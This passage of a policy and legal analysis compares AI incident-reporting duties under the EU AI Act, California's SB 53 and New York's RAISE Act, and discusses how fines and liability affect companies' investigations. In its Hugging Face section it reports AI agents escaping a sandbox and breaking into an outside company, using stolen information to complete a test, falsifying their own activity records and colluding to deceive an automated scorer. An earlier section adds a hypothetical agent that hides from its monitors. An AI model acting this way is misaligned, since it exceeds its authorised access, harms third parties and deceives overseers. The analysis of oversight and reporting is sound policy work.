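4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as damage. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or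 user.

These definitions exclude much of what a developer must report in Europe. In the invented case of the recipe app, a model's advice on storing garlic led to a death in Lyon. If the same thing happened in Los Angeles, the developer would not have to report it under SB 53, because it had not lost control of the model and one death is far below the threshold for a catastrophe. Developers also don't have to report the theft of a model's weights unless somebody is hurt as a result, whereas the AI Office expects them to report a serious theft immediately.

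Only the fourth kind requires no harm. If a model secretly disabled its developer's monitoring and was stopped before it did anything else, the incident could be reportable in California but would probably be only a near miss in the EU.

SB 53's whistleblower rules contain a second, slightly wider definition, which also counts a theft of weights that leads to property damage. This definition helps determine which employees the law protects, but doesn't change what the company must report.

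### Reporting in California

In California, a frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it. Members of the public can also report incidents, using the same confidential portal as developers. Cal OES describes the portal on its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page.

The report must include only four things: the date, the reasons the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the event involved internal use of a model. A developer that learns more later may amend its report but doesn't have to.

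If a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The rule is narrow because it covers only critical safety incidents, and most kinds require that someone has already been harmed. It matters most when more harm is likely, or when a model has deceived its developer and is now endangering people. For example, if an agent has hidden from its monitors that it controls the valves at a chlorine plant, the developer should warn the plant's emergency authorities within 24 hours and also send the state its 15-day report. SB 53 doesn't clearly say whether the warning replaces that report, but the two serve different purposes.

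Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services or the Attorney General may share them with the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after strongly considering the risks to trade secrets and security. From 1 January 2027, the Office must produce an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information about incidents. If only one or two occur in a year, the Office will struggle to say anything useful about them without revealing which company was involved.

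Only the Attorney General can sue for a penalty, which depends on the severity of the violation and can't exceed $1 million per violation.

### Does SB 53 require an investigation?

The reporting section of SB 53 does not require a developer to investigate or correct anything. The Office of Emergency Services must review the reports it receives, but SB 53 gives it no power to order a correction.

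SB 53 comes closest to imposing a duty to investigate in its whistleblower rules. A large developer must let employees who work on these risks report a danger anonymously within the company, and must give anyone who does monthly updates on its investigation and response. These rules presuppose an investigation, but only after an employee has reported a danger.

The more important route is the framework. A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a document describing how it manages catastrophic risks. Among other things, the framework must describe how the company:

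- identifies and responds to critical safety incidents
- decides when to update the framework, including any criteria that trigger an update
- reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when deciding to release a model or use it extensively inside the company

A large developer that doesn't follow its own framework faces the same penalty as one that fails to report an incident. Its promises about incidents therefore become legally binding, but the law doesn't specify how much the developer must promise. A California State Assembly analysis notes that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for these disclosures.

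SB 53 gives lawyers a reason to keep frameworks vague. Suppose one large developer's framework promises a root-cause analysis within 30 days of every critical safety incident and a new risk assessment before it resumes using the model, while another's promises to "respond appropriately". If each has an incident and does nothing beyond filing the state's form, only the first has clearly broken the law. A vague framework may, however, reduce trust in the company.

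The state would also have difficulty finding out about a broken promise. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), an advocacy paper, points out that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's own suspicions. A watchdog group made the first public accusation in February 2026, claiming that OpenAI had broken the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI disputes this. The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, according to Fortune (2026).

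A developer can also change its framework. It must review the framework at least once a year, and if it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. SB 53 doesn't stop a company from weakening its promises after an incident, though doing so would be awkward to justify publicly. A later change shouldn't excuse an earlier breach.

SB 53 could make a commitment under the EU's voluntary Code of Practice binding in California. The law requires a company's framework to cover how the company incorporates international standards and industry best practice. If a company that has signed the Code promises in its framework to do the root-cause analysis the Code describes, California could fine it for skipping that analysis after a critical safety incident.

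### Reassessing the risk under SB 53

SB 53 doesn't require a new risk assessment after an incident either. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, a large developer must send the state a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from its internal use of frontier models. A company that hasn't reassessed the risk since an incident has nothing new to summarise. Arnold and Llerena warn that tying a reporting duty to risk assessments, without setting minimum requirements for them, rewards companies that assess less often or less rigorously.

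Before releasing a substantially modified version of a model, a large developer must publish a transparency report summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results. A developer that heavily retrains a model after an incident may therefore have to publish a report that it would not need if it kept selling the old version. The EU's high-risk rules create a similar incentive to leave older systems unchanged.

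One general rule partly makes up for this by barring frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models. A developer that kept describing a model's risk as low after an incident had shown otherwise could break that rule, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

### What changed in New York

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original RAISE Act in December 2025. Berman and Oberfield explain in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (2025) that she often uses "chapter amendments", in which she agrees to sign a bill instead of vetoing it and the Legislature then revises it. She signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). That version repealed and replaced the earlier text.

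The most important change for incidents was to the definition. According to National Law Review, the earlier version defined "safety incident" to include theft or escape of model weights, unauthorised use of a model, and "critical failure of technical or administrative controls". The last phrase fits a sandbox escape better than anything in the final Act. The New York State Legislature's final *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* instead copies California's four kinds of critical safety incident word for word.

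National Law Review also lists a ban on retaliating against employees who report dangers, which the final Act doesn't contain. The amendment moved the start date from 90 days after enactment to 1 January 2027. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* adds that large developers must now file disclosure statements with the state and pay a share of the regulator's costs. Legislators had earlier removed a requirement for outside audits.

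### Reporting in New York

New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. The 72 hours start when the developer determines that a critical safety incident has occurred, or learns facts "sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has. Because of the second starting point, a company can't delay the deadline simply by putting off its decision. California's word "discovering" and the EU AI Act's phrase "becomes aware" make it easier to argue that the deadline doesn't start until the company has decided that an incident occurred.

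In New York, reports go to the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), part of the Department of Financial Services. The required contents and the 24-hour rule for imminent danger are the same as in California. Infobae reports that, according to DIGIT's website, the 24-hour warning doesn't replace the 72-hour report, a question California leaves open.

DIGIT may share incident reports with other government bodies, and must consider sending them to the Attorney General where appropriate. It may also share summaries of companies' internal-use risk assessments; California's sharing provision doesn't mention these summaries. Incident reports are exempt from New York's public records law. DIGIT's first annual report is due from 1 January 2028.

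Large developers must also register. Under the Act, they may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement that names their main owners and three contacts for official inquiries. They must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially. The state opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026 and expects companies to register by 1 January. A company that fails to file owes $1,000 a day plus its unpaid share of the regulator's costs.

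A large developer that fails to report an incident or breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Only the Attorney General can seek this penalty, because the Act gives victims no right to sue for violations. A new unit in the Attorney General's office will lead enforcement, according to Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026).

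New York's framework duty is almost the same as California's, except that a developer must describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject, including its response to incidents. California requires a developer to describe only how it "approaches" each subject, so a promise to "respond appropriately" would be harder to defend in New York.

The Act doesn't require an investigation, but DIGIT may consider additional reporting requirements, expressly including "post-critical safety incident information". It could therefore require reports on the cause of an incident and the corrections made by issuing a regulation, without a new law, if it finds that this would help safety and transparency.

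### Was the Hugging Face attack reportable?

In July 2026, Arnold and Llerena concluded that arguably none of the state laws required OpenAI to report its agents' break-in at Hugging Face. The first three kinds of critical safety incident each require a type of actual harm that nobody had reported. Only the fourth could apply, and Arnold and Llerena divide it into three conditions.

One requirement is that the agents used deception against OpenAI. Arnold and Llerena thought they might have, since the agents bypassed restrictions and tried to complete a test with stolen information. But one could also say the agents merely used every available means to solve their task, and in July the public didn't know whether they had tried to hide what they were doing.

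The deceptive behaviour must also have occurred outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. Because the law excludes only such evaluations, KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* goes too far in reporting that the law expressly excludes the kind OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena note that OpenAI meant its test to measure hacking ability in a controlled environment and, as far as the two knew, did not anticipate an attack on a real company.

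They considered the last condition, materially increased catastrophic risk, the hardest to meet. Autonomous hacking makes a model more dangerous, but so do most improvements in capability. An attack that injured nobody and caused limited financial loss also falls far short of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

METR's August inquiry has since found that agents falsified some of their own activity records and worked together to deceive the automated scorer. Falsifying records is fairly clearly a deceptive technique that can subvert monitoring, so the first condition now looks much easier to meet.

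The last condition depends on what "demonstrates" means. If the incident itself had to bring a catastrophe closer, Arnold and Llerena are probably right. But "demonstrates" more naturally refers to evidence, and an incident can be evidence that a risk is greater than the developer had thought. The agents evaded their developer's control and carried out a cyberattack without human oversight, two of the three forms of conduct listed in the definition of catastrophic risk. On that reading, there is a reasonable case that OpenAI had to report, although the link to mass harm remains speculative.

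California officials took the opposite view. Mission Local reports that an official from the Office of Emergency Services told a hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold". This was 16 days before OpenAI and METR published their findings. In a later statement to Mission Local, the Office said only that SB 53 doesn't make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

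The RAISE Act was not in force in July, but its definition is identical to California's, so the same attack in January 2027 would raise the same question. Only the deadline would differ. OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in on 20 July. If that discovery had triggered a duty to report, the deadline would have been 4 August in California and 23 July under New York's rule.

The break-ins by Anthropic's models are a weaker case under both laws. The models attacked outside organisations, but Anthropic found no evidence that they were deliberately dishonest, and nothing published suggests that they were trying to subvert its monitoring.

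California might have learned little even from a mandatory report, because OpenAI's public statement of 21 July had already named one of the models and described how the agents had escaped. Arnold and Llerena would require companies to report model theft and loss of control even if nobody is harmed, and would give regulators powers to investigate and obtain the details. They would also allow slower reporting for most incidents, so that companies can deal with the danger first.

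### Proposals to strengthen SB 53

In August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to serious incidents with models still in training or evaluation. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that the company defines these narrowly, as behaviour that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential data. That definition would cover the attack on Hugging Face, but probably not the unauthorised edits to the German wiki, since the agents apparently took no confidential information from it.

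On 18 September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend, among other things, how to make "a range of loss-of-control incidents" reportable, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The resulting report came out on 18 November. The main recommendations listed in CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* include wider incident reporting, a 48-hour deadline instead of 15 days, and a power for the state to order an emergency shutdown, but not a duty to find the cause of an incident.

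None of this was law by early December. On 1 December, Newsom said that four lawmakers had drafted bills based on the report and that he would issue an executive order the following week so that agencies could start preparing, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom plans executive order to fast-track AI safety laws* (2026). The new Legislature was due to be sworn in on 7 December. Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, has also promised "full incident reporting". California enacted two related laws in 2026, SB 813 and AB 1405, but Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) describes them as rules for organisations that verify and audit AI, not as changes to incident reporting.

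Illinois has a similar law, SB 315, which takes effect at the start of 2027 and adds independent audits of developers' compliance. The Trump administration has been trying to stop states from regulating AI on their own, but Congress remains deadlocked, according to The Next Web.

### The three regimes compared

| | EU model duty | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | One of four serious harms; the AI Office adds serious cybersecurity breaches | One of four kinds of critical safety incident | The same four kinds |
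| Deadline | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the Code | 15 days; 24 hours to an appropriate authority if danger is imminent | 72 hours; the same 24-hour rule |
| Recipient | AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | Office of Emergency Services | DIGIT, in the Department of Financial Services |
| Duty to find the cause | Not express in the Act; root-cause analysis under the Code | Only if the developer's framework promises it | Only if the framework promises it, unless DIGIT adds a rule |
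| Duty to revise the risk assessment | Continuing duty to assess and mitigate; updated Model Report under the Code | None specific to incidents, unless the framework promises it | None specific to incidents, unless the framework promises it |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation, large developers only | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation, large developers only |

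## Do liability and fines encourage or deter investigation?

An internal investigation can prevent an incident from happening again, but it also produces documents that regulators and victims can use against the company. A developer that discovers its staff ignored three warnings can make its product safer, but the discovery weakens its legal position. Fines and compensation therefore give companies a reason to prevent harm, but sometimes also discourage them from investigating whether they caused it.

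### When it pays not to look

Suppose a company receives complaints that its AI system has injured people, and thinks there is a 30% chance that the system is at fault. The following figures are invented:

- An investigation costs €0.5 million and always finds the fault if there is one.
- If the company finds a fault, it repairs the system for €1 million and pays the existing victims €8 million.
- If it doesn't investigate and outsiders discover the fault later, it pays the same €9 million, plus €11 million to people injured in the meantime.
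- If nobody discovers the fault, the company pays nothing.

Investigating costs the company 0.5 + 0.3 × (1 + 8) = €3.2 million on average. If q is the chance that outsiders discover an existing fault, not investigating costs 0.3 × q × 20 = €6q million on average. The costs are equal when q is about 53%.

| Chance that outsiders discover the fault | Penalty for not investigating | Cost of investigating | Cost of not investigating |
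|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | None | €3.2 million | €0.6 million |
| 60% | None | €3.2 million | €3.6 million |
| 10% | €100 million | €3.2 million | €3.6 million |

In all three cases, society is better off if the company investigates. On average, the investigation and any repair cost €0.8 million and prevent €3.3 million in further injuries. But with a 10% chance of discovery and no penalty, the company saves €2.6 million by not investigating.

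A penalty of €15 million would lower the break-even chance of discovery from 53% to about 30%, while one of about €1 million, roughly California's maximum, would lower it only to 51%. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, a fine of 3% would be €600 million, so investigating would be cheaper even if the chance of discovery were only 2%. That assumes the regulator imposes the maximum, which it may seldom do.

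The example leaves out companies' concern for their reputation and engineers' desire to fix their product. Anthropic searched its own records in July 2026 and disclosed three break-ins that no outsider had made public, so companies don't decide on legal costs alone.

### What the EU can fine

Under Article 101 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for intentionally or negligently infringing the Act. This includes failing to report a serious incident under Article 55. A provider can't easily defend itself by claiming ignorance, because Article 55 also requires it to keep track of incidents, and choosing not to look for them may itself be an infringement.

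It is less clear whether providers of high-risk systems can be fined for failing to report an incident. Article 99(4) sets a maximum fine of €15 million or 3% of turnover for breaches of the provisions it lists. Latham & Watkins write that failing to report can lead to a fine of that size, but the list in the amended text in Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties* doesn't include Article 73, which contains the reporting duty.

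An authority could impose the same maximum fine for breaches of other duties. Article 99(4) covers the provider's obligations under Article 16, which include the duty in Article 20 to investigate and correct risks. Springlex's *Article 16 Obligations of providers of high-risk AI systems* shows that Article 16 also requires a quality management system that complies with Article 17, which in turn requires a procedure for reporting serious incidents. A provider with no such procedure is clearly in breach. A provider that had a good procedure but ignored it could argue that the required system was in place, although an authority might reply that a procedure has to be followed to count as in place.

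Member states can also punish a breach of Article 73 directly. As adopted, Article 99(1) requires them to lay down penalties for "any infringement" of the Act, but leaves the amount to national law. The penalty for the same failure to report could therefore differ between member states.

The AI Office has a clearer power to issue fines over the systems it supervises, such as an AI recruitment agent sold by the developer of its underlying model. Under the new Article 75c, it can fine breaches of any applicable provision, "including those not listed in Article 99(4)". That wording also suggests lawmakers knew the list was incomplete, which makes Latham & Watkins' reading harder to defend.

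| Failure | Maximum fine |
|---|---|
| A model developer doesn't report a serious incident | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| A deployer doesn't report a serious incident | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| A high-risk system's provider doesn't investigate or correct a risk | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| A provider supervised by the AI Office doesn't report a serious incident | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
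| Any other high-risk system's provider doesn't report a serious incident | Set by national law, unless another listed duty applies |
| A company gives a national authority a misleading answer to a request | €7.5 million or 1% of turnover |

The higher figure normally applies, but Article 99 applies the lower one to small and medium-sized companies and to slightly larger "small mid-caps". The fines for high-risk systems will matter in practice only once the underlying duties apply, from December 2027 at the earliest.

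A hospital that fails to report an incident oddly risks a larger fixed maximum fine than the company that built the faulty system. The difference is smaller than it looks because a serious incident usually also reveals a risk, and a provider that doesn't investigate that risk breaches Article 20.

The fine for misleading information also has a gap. Article 99(5) covers information given "in reply to a request", so it doesn't clearly cover a misleading incident report that a provider sends unprompted. Article 101 is broader because its wording on misleading information doesn't expressly depend on a request.

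The AI Office can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover on a company whose systems it supervises. The penalties continue until the company answers a formal request or carries out an ordered correction. They suit investigations better than a single fine because the company can stop them at any time by cooperating.

### Does an honest report reduce the fine?

Under Article 99(7), an authority deciding on a fine must take account of all relevant circumstances, including:

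- whether the company itself notified the infringement
- how far it cooperated to remedy the infringement and limit its effects
- what it did to reduce the harm to the people affected
- whether it acted intentionally or negligently
- what it gained, or what losses it avoided, through the infringement

If a company ignored complaints to save the €0.5 million cost of an investigation, as in the example above, the last factor lets an authority take back that saving by treating it as a reason for a higher fine.

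Article 101 gives model developers less reassurance. It refers to the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, and to commitments under codes of practice, but doesn't mention self-reporting. A developer that signed the Code and reported on time can expect some credit for keeping its commitments. One that didn't sign has to rely on the general principle that a fine must be proportionate. The Commission promises that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but that promise doesn't include a lower fine.

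An honest report may also lead to an order to correct a system or stop using it. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) quotes Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam, who expects such orders to outnumber large fines in the first year and thinks a company could lose more from one than from a one-time penalty.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the European Commission order urgent interim measures before it opens proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. It can do this if there is a risk of serious damage and an infringement seems likely at first sight. A developer's own incident report might supply the evidence. This is hard on an honest company, but a regulator can't ignore a dangerous model just because its developer reported it.

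Waiting for the limitation period to run out is risky. Under the implementing regulation, the Commission has five years to impose a fine, and each formal request for information restarts the period, up to ten years in total. If the conduct is continuing, the period begins only when the conduct stops, and a failure to report arguably continues until the company reports.

### Claims for damages

Regulators' fines don't go to the people an AI system has injured. In Europe, they can claim compensation under the Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, which covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. The directive treats software as a product and the provider of an AI system as its manufacturer. The manufacturer is liable for harm caused by a defect even if it wasn't careless.

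The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link, which can be very difficult with a complex system. Article 9 therefore lets a court order the company to disclose relevant evidence once the claimant has made a plausible case. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court must protect trade secrets.

Under Article 10, the court presumes that the product was defective if:

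- the company fails to disclose the evidence as ordered
- the product breaches mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm
- an obvious malfunction caused the harm during reasonably foreseeable use

If the product is defective and the damage is typical of the defect, the court also presumes that the defect caused the damage. In very complex cases, it must presume the defect, the causal link or both if the claimant shows that they are likely but faces excessive difficulties in proving them. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

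In the invented case of the woman in Brno whose hip broke when lift doors closed on her, the manufacturer's tests showed that its camera system missed people in dark clothing in 9 of 100 door closings. If she sues, the court can order the manufacturer to hand over those results, which would be strong evidence for her case. If the manufacturer had not run the tests, her lawyers would have to pay for their own or persuade the court that the case is complex enough for a presumption.

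A manufacturer that never ran the tests is less protected than it may seem, because the directive doesn't require the victim to show that the manufacturer knew about the defect. Manufacturers can usually escape liability for a defect that nobody could have discovered, but that defence depends on the objective state of scientific knowledge, not on what the company itself found out. A manufacturer that controls its software after sale can also be liable for failing to supply a necessary safety update, which it can't write without knowing what is wrong.

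Recalls create a similar worry because, under Article 7, a court deciding whether a product was defective must take a recall into account. But a recall doesn't by itself create a presumption of defect, according to the directive's recitals. A later, better version doesn't prove on its own that the earlier one was defective either. A company can therefore correct a system without conceding every claim, although its reasons for the correction may still help claimants.

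The directive leaves out much of what the AI Act calls a serious incident. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. Claims can't cover property used exclusively for professional purposes, or data used for any professional purpose. Discrimination, breaches of privacy and pure financial loss are not enough by themselves. It is also uncertain whether the directive covers harmful advice from a chatbot, because under its recitals information is not a product.

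Public attention to the 2026 incidents has focused on regulators. The directive would be of little use in suing the companies involved. Hugging Face is a company, so it couldn't claim under the directive even if the break-in had happened after December. It would have to rely on contract, negligence or computer-misuse law. People whose personal data the agents may have taken could claim under data protection law instead.

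In 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to help with claims that depend on fault, which the product directive doesn't cover. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume a link between a company's fault and the AI system's output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. An applicant rejected by a biased recruitment system therefore depends mainly on discrimination law. Under that law, the employer must disprove discrimination once there is enough evidence to presume it. But the findings that would provide this evidence are often held by the software company, which may not be a party to the case.

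### Who can obtain the findings?

The AI Office may use information it collects under its new powers over AI systems only for the purposes of the AI Act. Like the confidentiality rules in Article 78, this limit protects the authority's copy of a report, but it doesn't stop a court from ordering the company to produce its own copy.

The implementing regulation also limits a model developer's access to the Commission's file on it. The developer sees the documents cited in the preliminary findings, with secrets removed. Normally, only named outside lawyers and experts can see the rest unredacted. A business that volunteers evidence accepts that the developer may get access to it under these rules. If Hugging Face gave the Commission its security records, for example, OpenAI's outside lawyers might eventually read them.

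The implementing regulation contains no rules on self-incrimination or on legal privilege, which protects certain communications with lawyers. The Commission would probably apply the principles that the EU's Court of Justice developed in competition cases. Those principles protect communications made for the company's defence with independent lawyers qualified in Europe, but not advice from in-house lawyers or from lawyers qualified only in the United States. OpenAI and Anthropic, both based in California, might therefore have to give the Commission a report that an American court would protect.

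Under the same line of cases, the Commission can require a company to supply facts and existing documents, even if they show an infringement, but it can't force the company to give answers that admit the infringement. Applied to an incident report, this principle would let the AI Office require a developer to state that an employee dismissed an alert on 27 June, but not that the developer thereby breached Article 55. A root-cause analysis comes close to such an admission, however, because a good one explains which safeguards failed and why.

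### What happens when lawyers run the investigation

Cybersecurity offers the best evidence of how fear of lawsuits affects an investigation. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) draws on more than sixty interviews with lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers, regulators and others. In the United States, companies often have a law firm hire the investigators after a cyberattack, because this can keep the findings out of later lawsuits. The paper cites the security company CrowdStrike, which reported that outside lawyers directed 49% of its investigations in 2020.

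The interviews showed that lawyers often restrict investigators' contact with the client, tell them not to recommend security improvements and limit which employees see their conclusions. Lawyers also insist on hiring security firms that know little about the client's networks. They frequently refuse to give written findings to regulators, insurers or the police, and increasingly tell investigators not to write a final report at all. One investigator described working for a company lawyer who specialised in real estate and didn't understand what was going on.

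These practices follow from how American courts decide whether a report is privileged. Judges consider who hired, supervised and paid the investigators, whom they worked with, and what they wrote. A report full of advice for engineers looks like ordinary business advice, so a lawyer who wants to keep it privileged has a reason to leave the advice out. As a result, the people who could prevent future attacks learn less about what happened.

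The study shows how and why lawyers restrict investigations, but its interviews can't show how many later attacks this causes or what companies would do without privilege. Some might investigate even less. American claimants have traditionally had much wider access to a company's documents than European ones, so the pressure to restrict investigations has probably been weaker in Europe. The new Product Liability Directive narrows that difference in access.

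The Code of Practice requires almost the opposite of what Schwarcz and colleagues describe. A signatory must send the AI Office a written root-cause analysis and look for failures in its own safeguards. In most American courts, a company that gives a privileged document to a regulator can no longer withhold it from claimants. A developer's lawyers may therefore prefer to have a factual investigation for the AI Office and a separate, confidential one for legal advice. This is acceptable if the engineers and the AI Office get everything they need from the factual investigation. But if the confidential investigation finds the real cause and the report to the AI Office omits it, the report is misleading.

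### How aviation separates safety from blame

Under international aviation rules, the only purpose of an accident investigation is to prevent further accidents. Other authorities decide who was to blame. EU law requires each member country to have an independent body for these investigations. It also protects witness statements and cockpit recordings, but a court or another competent authority can allow disclosure if the benefits outweigh the harm to future investigations. In the United States, claimants can't use the accident investigation board's report as evidence in a damages case, but they can generally use its investigators' factual reports.

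This separation works partly because passengers don't depend on the investigation for compensation. On most international flights, the airline must pay for death or injury up to a fixed amount without proof of fault. Somebody injured by an AI system has no such guarantee. The Product Liability Directive removes the need to prove carelessness, but the victim must still prove a defect, which often requires information that only the company has.

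Incidents in aviation are also hard to keep quiet. According to Wei and Heim, the American aviation regulator runs at least eight voluntary reporting programmes for different groups of employees, including pilots, flight attendants, technicians and air traffic controllers. They also cite an estimate that 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife reach the regulator's reporting systems. But people are rarely blamed for hitting wildlife, so the estimate doesn't show that they are equally willing to report their own mistakes.

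But the overlap between programmes is useful. In the wildlife study, air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports in the database and added details to another 7% that others had filed. An AI developer's engineers, outside testers and customers also see different parts of an incident. If each group has its own reporting channel, the company has less reason to expect an incident to stay secret.

### Protected reports and the victims' objection

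Schwarcz and colleagues propose protecting documents produced during an incident response, whether or not a lawyer is involved. In return, a company that was attacked would have to disclose specific forensic evidence and analysis. Investigators could then write frank recommendations, and regulators and claimants could still establish what happened.

German data protection law already has a narrower safeguard. Authorities need a company's consent to use its data breach notification in proceedings to fine it. The AI Act has no equivalent. A similar rule for incident reports would remove some of the fear of reporting, and authorities could still impose fines based on other evidence.

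The main objection to protection is that victims, who already know less than the company, would find it harder to get compensation. The earlier example shows when that objection is strongest. Suppose a law barred victims from using the company's findings, and the average payment to existing victims fell from €8 million to €3 million. Investigating would then cost the company an average of €1.7 million instead of €3.2 million.

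If outsiders have a 30% chance of discovering the fault, not investigating costs the company €1.8 million, so the protection leads it to investigate. If there is a fault, the existing victims receive €3 million. Without the protection, the company would not investigate, and those victims would have only a 30% chance of receiving €8 million, or €2.4 million on average. Investigating also prevents further injuries, because the company repairs the system.

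But if the chance of discovery is 60%, the company would have investigated anyway, so the protection costs the victims €5 million and achieves nothing. Broad protection is therefore hard to justify for a fatal accident that journalists and police are already examining. It makes more sense for near misses and for patterns that only the company can find in its own data.

The law can also limit this protection. A court could refuse to accept investigators' opinions, their recommendations and later repairs as proof of a defect, but still order the company to hand over logs, test results and the faulty version of the model. The company would lose the protection if it had destroyed evidence or misled the authority. The objection would still partly stand, because raw logs are of little use to a claimant who can't afford an expert to interpret them. The Product Liability Directive helps somewhat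 by requiring companies to make disclosed evidence accessible and understandable if the court considers this proportionate.

### Making it harder not to look

With an independent investigator, the company no longer decides whether to investigate. When the AI Office appoints outside experts to evaluate a model, it can give them as much access as the developer's employees have. The Commission can also require the developer to switch off logs that would show what the experts are testing. These powers cover model evaluations, though, and don't create a permanent body that investigates every serious AI incident.

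There are also few people to do the work. When the Commission assesses an expert's independence, it must consider any contracts the expert has had with AI developers in at least the previous 12 months. METR, which examined the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, may struggle to meet that standard because of its agreements with those companies. But the Commission only has to consider such contracts, so it could still appoint an experienced group that has them. A strict approach would protect the investigation from a developer's influence but exclude many of the people who understand its models.

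Whistleblowers can increase the chance of discovery at little cost. The AI Office has a secure inbox where people connected with a developer can report anonymously and answer follow-up questions, according to Help Net Security. EU law also protects people from retaliation if they report breaches of the AI Act. An employee in San Francisco would probably have to rely on California law for that protection, even when reporting to the AI Office.

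A company that builds products on someone else's model can also complain to the Commission that the model's developer has broken its duties, including those on incidents. Members of the public can use a separate form to complain about AI systems that the AI Office supervises, but not about whether model developers have met their duties. Neither kind of complaint is anonymous, so a small company may hesitate to accuse the supplier whose model runs its only product.

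None of these people can report a problem that nobody has examined. An employee may know that customers have complained about a system without knowing that it fails one group of patients three times as often as another. The law therefore also needs to punish providers that fail to investigate. For high-risk systems, Article 20 comes closest to doing this, because it requires the provider to investigate a known risk immediately and carries the maximum fine of €15 million.

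Providers required to investigate can still do so superficially and conclude that the cause is unknown. A written final report makes this easier to detect, so authorities should insist on one, even though the cybersecurity interviews showed that cautious lawyers increasingly try to avoid such reports.
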